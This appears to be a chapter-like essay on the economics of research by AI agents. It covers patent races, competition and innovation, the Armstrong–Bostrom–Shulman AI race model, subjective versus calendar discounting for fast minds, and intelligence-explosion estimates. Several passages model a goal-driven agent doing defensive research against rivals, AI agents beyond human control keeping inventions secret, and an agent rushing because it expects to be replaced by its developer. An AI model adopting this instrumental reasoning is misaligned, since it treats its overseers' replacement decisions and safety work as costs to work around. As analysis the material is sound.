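A threat from a rival can outweigh the replacement effect. In the earlier example, a monopolist would gain $500 by cutting its unit cost from $60 to $40. Suppose a newcomer will patent the method if the monopolist doesn't. The newcomer could then sell at just under $60, take all the customers and earn about $800, leaving the monopolist with nothing. If the monopolist gets the patent first, it earns $900. It should therefore pay up to $900 for the patent, which is more than the patent is worth to the newcomer and nearly twice what the monopolist would have paid without a rival.

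Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described this incentive in 1982. It exists only if the biggest spender is almost certain to win and the newcomer has no other way into the market. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that the result also assumes the winner cannot sell the patent. If the winner can, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race. In the example, the newcomer could patent the method and sell the patent to the monopolist for between $800 and $900.

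The incentive is also weaker if success is uncertain. In a 1983 model by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, a monopolist invests less than a newcomer when the invention would be so good that the old method could no longer compete, because the monopolist keeps its existing profit for as long as neither succeeds. Even a leader that invests heavily may lose to one of many challengers. In Gilbert's example, a leader that spends twice as much as each of eight equally capable rivals has only a 20 percent chance of making the next discovery.

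### Does competition increase invention?

In theory, competition can encourage or discourage research, and the best-known study found both effects. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, examined 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and treated low profit margins as a sign of strong competition. Patents rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They estimated that patents peaked at a profit margin of about 5 percent, after subtracting the cost of capital, and that an industry with a margin of 10 percent had over a third fewer patents.

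Because invention can itself change profit margins, Aghion and colleagues used changes in competition that came from privatization, the European single market and decisions by Britain's competition authority. They found a similar result.

The effect of competition on invention may depend on how close companies are to each other in technology. When two companies are level, strong competition leaves both with little profit, so each has much to gain by moving ahead. A company that has fallen behind earns little in any case, and strong competition reduces what it would gain by catching up. As competition increases, more industries have one company ahead and another behind, so competition eventually discourages more invention than it encourages.

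Later results vary by country and by how researchers group the data. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, list studies that found the same upside-down U in France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and South Korea, and others that found a negative relationship in the United States and a positive one in Spain. They conclude that the upside-down U has held up reasonably well and that competition increases invention more often than it reduces it, though Griffith was one of the original researchers. Canêdo Pinheiro and Lage Sousa (2025), in *Is there an inverted-U relationship*, confirmed the upside-down U, but found that invention simply rose with competition when they used broader industry categories.

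Data on individual projects avoid that problem. *Competition and Innovation Revisited* (Garfinkel and Hammoudeh, 2025) studied what happened after American regulators gave a promising drug "breakthrough" status, which suddenly put one company ahead. Rivals generally changed their research most in markets that had been moderately competitive beforehand. Since a company's position affects its response, an agent level with its rivals probably has the most reason to invent, while one far behind may do better to copy.

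### Research an agent would otherwise skip

A rival can make research worthwhile even for an impatient agent. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the earlier five-year research project is worth about $500 less than its cost of $6,000. Suppose a rival will have the same invention in five years and will use it to take business from the agent unless the agent has it too. If losing that business would cost the agent more than about $260 a year, the research is worth doing.

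An agent with a small goal can have an even stronger reason. The agent that wants 32 paperclips would normally ignore this invention. But suppose the agent values its paperclips at $10,000, and a rival with better technology would have a 70 percent chance of stopping it from making them, perhaps by buying up all the wire. Research that removed this threat would be worth $7,000. In general, defensive research that costs F pays when

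q × V > F,

where q is the reduction in the chance of losing the goal and V is what the goal is worth. The number of paperclips doesn't matter.

A rival's invention threatens the agent only if it comes while the agent still has something to lose. If the agent can make its paperclips this afternoon and doesn't need to guard them afterward, a rival's invention in five years is irrelevant. The agent may also have cheaper defenses than research, such as buying the wire early or making an agreement with the rival. If two rivals would each spend $6,000 on research only to avoid falling behind the other, both would be better off agreeing not to do it, provided each could check that the other was keeping the agreement.

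A singleton has no such reason to invent, because nobody can overtake it. It only has to weigh its own costs and benefits. But a superintelligent agent may be unsure whether it is alone. Bostrom notes that if competitors had already claimed the resources of space, an agent that started late might have nothing left to settle. He says the possibility of unknown rivals may be an important exception to his argument, and that we don't fully understand how it would change an agent's reasons.

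### Races between AI developers

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins. The winner's system avoids disaster with probability s. A team values winning safely at 1, disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

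Suppose the teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by D. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − D, which is also about what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, so the second team will try to overtake if s is above D/e. If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and each team considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster (e = 1), the leader's highest safety level that doesn't prompt the second team to overtake is 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, that level rises to 0.6. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

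Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger can increase when there are more teams or when teams know more about each other's skill. The model leaves out the option of stopping, and it assumes that teams can choose an exact probability of disaster, which real teams can't do. But it shows that a race can change which research an agent does, as well as how much. A team may neglect safety research it would have considered worthwhile without rivals.

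Whether AI systems would race depends on whose benefits they count. Suppose two agents want 600 units each, so the $6,000 invention would save each $3,600. Neither would pay for it alone, even though their combined savings of $7,200 would exceed its cost. An agent that weighted the other's savings more than two-thirds as heavily as its own would do the research by itself. If the agents merged their goals completely, they would count all the spillovers, the benefits that would otherwise go to someone who hadn't paid.

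Copies of the same AI system need not share a goal in this sense. Two copies with identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training) could be rivals if each wants to make the most paperclips itself, or if they work for different customers. Sharing weights or skills would still make it easier to copy each other's discoveries. Bostrom suggests that software agents might swap memories and download skills, so an agent might not need research experience of its own to use another's discovery. Agents with different goals would then be more tempted to wait for someone else to invent.

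AI developers have matched each other quite quickly. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on many reasoning tests, and published its weights and an account of its methods. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models with downloadable weights were on average about three months behind the best models overall. Such gaps don't show how much developers copy each other, since developers may also read the same papers, hire each other's staff or have the same idea independently.

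A three-month lead is worth little unless the developer can use it to win customers or start on the next model early. If an advance costs $6,000 and brings in $3,000 a year only while nobody else has it, three months of exclusive use earns $750. But an agent that uses the advance to reduce its own costs keeps saving money after others copy it. Fast copying therefore discourages an agent that wants to sell its inventions more than one that wants to use them.

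Patents may not help AI systems much. American and British courts have ruled that an AI system can't be named as the inventor on a patent, although companies can patent some inventions that people make with AI. A twenty-year patent also requires a government that can enforce it, and nobody could enforce one between AI agents that had escaped human control or were more powerful than any court. Such agents might keep their inventions secret and so repeat each other's work.

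They might also be able to make agreements that people can't. Bostrom suggests that an agent could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify that it had. The two agents that each wanted 1,500 units could then split the cost of the research immediately, instead of spending years waiting for each other to go first. Each would pay $3,000 and save $9,000.

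## Research by agents that think much faster than people

Research takes people years partly because they think slowly, and an AI system might think much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan 2024) quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom imagines a copy of a human brain running on a computer at 10,000 times normal speed. The copy could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. But a falling teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the floor, and a one-year experiment would seem to last 10,000 years. Whether this makes research more or less attractive depends on how much of a project is thinking, and on whether the agent measures delay in calendar time or in the time it experiences.

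### Steps that faster thinking doesn't shorten

Suppose a project needs H years of thinking at human speed, C years of computing, such as running simulations, and P years of physical steps, such as building equipment or growing cells. If the steps follow one another, an agent that thinks k times as fast as a person finishes in

H/k + C + P

years. Take a project that would take people ten years: six of thinking, one of computing and three of physical work. An agent that thinks 10 times as fast finishes in 4.6 years, and one that thinks 100 times as fast finishes in 4.06. Even at unlimited speed, the project takes four years. The first tenfold increase in speed saves 5.4 years, and all further increases together save only about seven months.

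The year of computing is usually easier to shorten than the physical work. If the agent rents ten times as many computers and can divide the calculation among them, the total falls from 4.06 years to 3.16. It may also be able to run some physical tests at the same time, but not when one test depends on the result of another.

Suppose an agent pays $6,000 up front for research that will save it $3,000 a year forever once the research is finished. Thinking 100 times as fast shortens the research from ten years to 4.06, which cuts the payback period from 12 years to about six. At a discount rate of 20 percent, this raises the present value of the savings from $2,030 to $6,660, enough to justify the $6,000 cost. At 1 percent, it raises their value by only 6 percent.

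### The same project by two clocks

This calculation discounts by calendar time, but an agent might instead discount by subjective time, which measures how much thinking it does. At 100 times human speed, 4.06 calendar years are 406 subjective years, of which the agent spends six on the project's thinking and 400 waiting for everything else.

The table shows how much of a prize's value is left if it arrives at the end of the research and the agent discounts it at 5 percent a year, with years measured by either clock.

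| Thinking speed | Ten-year project, calendar clock | Ten-year project, subjective clock | Ten years of pure thought, calendar clock | Ten years of pure thought, subjective clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 10 times human | 79% | 10% | 95% | 61% |
| 100 times human | 82% | almost nothing | 99.5% | 61% |

Faster thought makes both projects more attractive if the agent discounts by calendar time. If it discounts by subjective time, faster thought makes no difference to the project that is all thought, but makes the one with physical steps much less attractive. Doubling the agent's thinking speed lowers the discounted value of that project's prize from 61 to 50 percent of its full value.

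Research done by thought alone keeps its full value to a fast agent only if the benefits also arrive at the agent's own pace. A better algorithm for thinking meets this condition, because an agent that thinks 100 times as fast as people can use it 100 times as often. A cheaper way to make paperclips may not, if the factory still makes the same number each year. If the fast agent discounts at 5 percent per subjective year, savings of $3,000 per subjective year that start after ten subjective years are worth $36,400 to it. Savings of $3,000 per calendar year that start at the same time are worth only $364.

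In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) describes an economy of "uploads", human minds copied into computers. Interest rates would seem lower to a fast upload, so investing would be less attractive. For an upload running at 100 times human speed, 5 percent a year is only 0.05 percent per subjective year. If fast uploads could also make wealth grow faster in proportion to their speed, market interest rates would rise to match, and slower people would have more reason to save.

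Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) argues that faster minds by themselves should not increase growth much. The economy it describes grows quickly mainly because factories can make workers as fast as they make other equipment. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson guessed that this economy would double every month, compared with every 15 years today, and that a typical copied mind would run at 1,000 times human speed. Growth would then speed up less than thought, so the economy would grow by only about 0.8 percent in each year as that mind experiences it, compared with about 4.6 percent a year for us.

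Hanson also expects that slow physical transport would strongly discourage such minds from space travel. At 1,000 times human speed, waiting 40 years for a probe to produce benefits would feel like waiting 40,000 years. Hanson's minds are copies of people, so they share human impatience, but Bostrom's singleton might not mind waiting.

### Which clock would a goal use?

When an agent's goal is about the outside world, its time horizon is probably best measured in calendar time. An agent that wants 32 paperclips by Friday has no reason to care how many thoughts it has before then. Most risks also depend on calendar time. If a company plans to replace a model on a certain date, thinking faster doesn't bring that date forward, so the model can finish more work before then.

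Subjective time makes more sense if the goal concerns the agent's own experience, or if the agent wears out with use. Hanson suggests that uploads might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. Training could also make an agent measure time subjectively. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step in the earlier example, a reward loses half its value after about 69 steps, which is 69 days for an agent that takes one step a day and 69 seconds for one that takes one step a second. It is unclear whether an agent trained this way would discount its own long-term plans at the same rate.

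An agent with a subjective clock may be able to avoid the problem by pausing. If it stops thinking during the four years of computing and physical work, only six subjective years pass, and the prize keeps 74 percent of its value, more than it keeps for a person who works on the project for ten years. However, a paused agent can't respond to a rival, notice that an experiment has gone wrong or work on anything else. Slowing down and returning to full speed only when results arrive might work better.

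### A proof in four days and a drug trial that takes at least a year

Mathematical research is almost entirely thinking. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents settled a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. They proved that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them, and another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

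Much of this speed came from using many agents at once. If all 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have done a combined 100 years or so of work. They produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 41 per agent per second, which is fast but far less than 10,000 times human speed. Dividing the work helped because groups could try different approaches and share what they found. Nearly 100 agents also solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, and OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on the main problem.

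The 88 hours leave out some of what led to the proof. OpenAI had to train the model first, and it chose its targets after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. Even a rumor can help a researcher by suggesting which hard problem is worth trying now. This one turned out to concern the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had made progress on the problem without viscosity. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI adopted their method. OpenAI denies having seen their work, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

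Research can be much slower when it needs patients, as with rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine (2026) used AI to find both the protein to target and the molecule that targets it. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that after 12 weeks of an earlier trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 milliliters more air on average, while patients on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. In July 2026, Insilico announced the start of the Phase 3 trial, the last large test before a company seeks approval. It will follow about 320 patients for 52 weeks.

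Even if Insilico's software had found the drug instantly, the trial would take at least a year. To an agent that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, those 52 weeks would last about 100 subjective years. As with the slow cancer trials, a quicker way to measure success would shorten the wait. If regulators accepted results after 12 weeks, each patient's part would be 40 weeks shorter, though the trial might then miss harm that appears later.

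### Thinking more to test less

So far, we have assumed a fixed number of experiments, but a fast thinker could plan research differently. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superintelligence, grants that thinking a thousand times faster would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, but argues that experiments would slow AI systems down less than people expect. A fast thinker might find the answer in old data, design a quicker test, or run many tests at once, even if each is less reliable. It might also build a device that works whichever theory is right.

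Human engineers already make this trade. They test software constantly because changes are cheap, but think much longer before launching a space probe. Suppose the agent in the ten-year project can halve the four years of computing and physical work by doing ten times as much thinking, and halve them again with another tenfold increase. The project then takes this long:

| Thinking speed | 6 years of thinking | 60 years of thinking | 600 years of thinking |
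|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 years | 62 years | 601 years |
| 100 times human | 4.06 years | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 10,000 times human | 4 years | 2 years | 1.06 years |

People should do the experiments, and the fastest agent should do a hundred times as much thinking and finish in about a year. But these numbers are invented, and existing data doesn't contain some facts. For example, no amount of thought about old trials can guarantee that a new drug is safe after a year of use.

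Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. A common formula for how much faster thinking speeds up a project is

speedup = (0.6 × k^ρ + 0.4)^(1/ρ),

where 0.6 is the weight on thinking and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is −1, this is the same as the original calculation with fixed steps. If the elasticity is below 1, there is a limit to what faster thinking can achieve.

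| Elasticity | Greatest possible speedup | Shortest time for the ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 times | 4 years |
| 0.67 | 6.25 times | 19 months |
| 0.83 | 98 times | 5 weeks |
| 1 or more | no limit | no minimum |

### How far can AI speed up AI research?

The elasticity is central to a dispute about AI research, which consists largely of thinking and computing. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that AI systems able to do this research could improve their own software, use the better software to improve it further, and so progress extremely fast without more chips. Training a new model takes months, and testing ideas often requires expensive computing, but they think developers may be able to work around both obstacles.

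Davidson and Houlden estimate, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, that such an explosion has about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. These estimates are judgments, since nobody has yet observed the process from start to finish.

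Epoch AI objects that if thinking and computing can't easily replace each other, the acceleration will last only until computing runs short. It also says that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity. Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought works out what this objection implies in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* At an elasticity of 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster. (The table above gives 98 because it puts more weight on thinking. With equal weights, the limit is 32.) A 30-fold speedup would still fit a year's progress into 12 days, so a limit may hardly matter. But at an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the limit would be only twofold.

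Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during this period. A larger increase in computing per employee in response suggests that computing can replace labor more easily. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which implies no limit.

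But AI models also grew, so an experiment on a model near the size of the largest ones needed more computing. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing, they estimated an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. They had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If that ratio changed much over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

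The weight on thinking also matters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts it at 0.7, because labor accounts for about 70 percent of American R&D spending. With an elasticity of 1, thinking 100 times as fast would then multiply research effort by 25. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts two-thirds of the weight on computing instead, which would reduce the multiple to less than five. It estimates that each round of software improvement would then lead to a smaller one, so progress would slow. It proposes giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets, which would be a much better test than the spending records of four companies.

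Besides computing for experiments, research could run short of human labor, data, or the computing needed to train models and run them as researchers, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI systems that do more research with the same computing from systems that can take over tasks only humans could do before. If a project takes people ten years, including one year on a task the AI system can't do, making the system faster will never get the project below a year. The paper's model leaves out shortages of computing for experiments, so it doesn't settle the dispute with Epoch AI. METR's estimate that one measure of OpenAI's progress sped up sevenfold in 2026 doesn't settle it either, since extra computing may have contributed.

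Delays also matter more to some agents than to society. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that fixed lags of a few years would delay, but not prevent, a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. But even a 
delay of that length would be too long for an AI system that expects its developer to replace it next year with one that has different goals.

### What a fast but impatient agent would study first

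The agent in this example thinks 100 times as fast as a person and discounts at 100 percent per calendar year, perhaps because it expects to last only a year on average. It would make the same choices as an equally fast agent that discounts at 1 percent per subjective year. Each of the four projects below would take people ten years.

| Project | Thinking at human speed | Computing and physical steps | Time the agent needs | Share of the prize's value left |
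|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | 10 years | none | 5 weeks | 90% |
| A better algorithm | 9.5 years | 6 months | 7 months | 55% |
| The mixed project above | 6 years | 4 years | 4.06 years | 1.7% |
| A drug that needs long trials | 3 years | 7 years | 7.03 years | 0.09% |

Mathematics and software therefore come first. The agent can also use new software immediately, including in its next project. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also starts with AI systems improving software, then considers better chip designs and the production of more chips. Each of these depends more on factories than the one before, so an impatient agent would probably pursue them in the same order.

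When a project has physical steps, the agent should first look for ways to shorten them. If 60 years' worth of thinking halves the slow part of the mixed project, as in the earlier example, the remaining share of the prize's value rises from 1.7 to 7.4 percent. That might justify the project if the prize is large enough.

The agent could also do only the thinking and sell the result to someone more patient. The six years of thinking in the mixed project would take it 22 days. Suppose the finished invention will be worth $1 million and the remaining work costs $200,000, payable at the start. A buyer who discounts at 5 percent should pay up to about $619,000 for the design. A fast, impatient agent might therefore design drugs and spacecraft that it would never develop itself. This works only if most of the thinking comes before the tests. In drug research, thinking and testing usually alternate,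 because each trial raises questions that nobody could have answered in advance.
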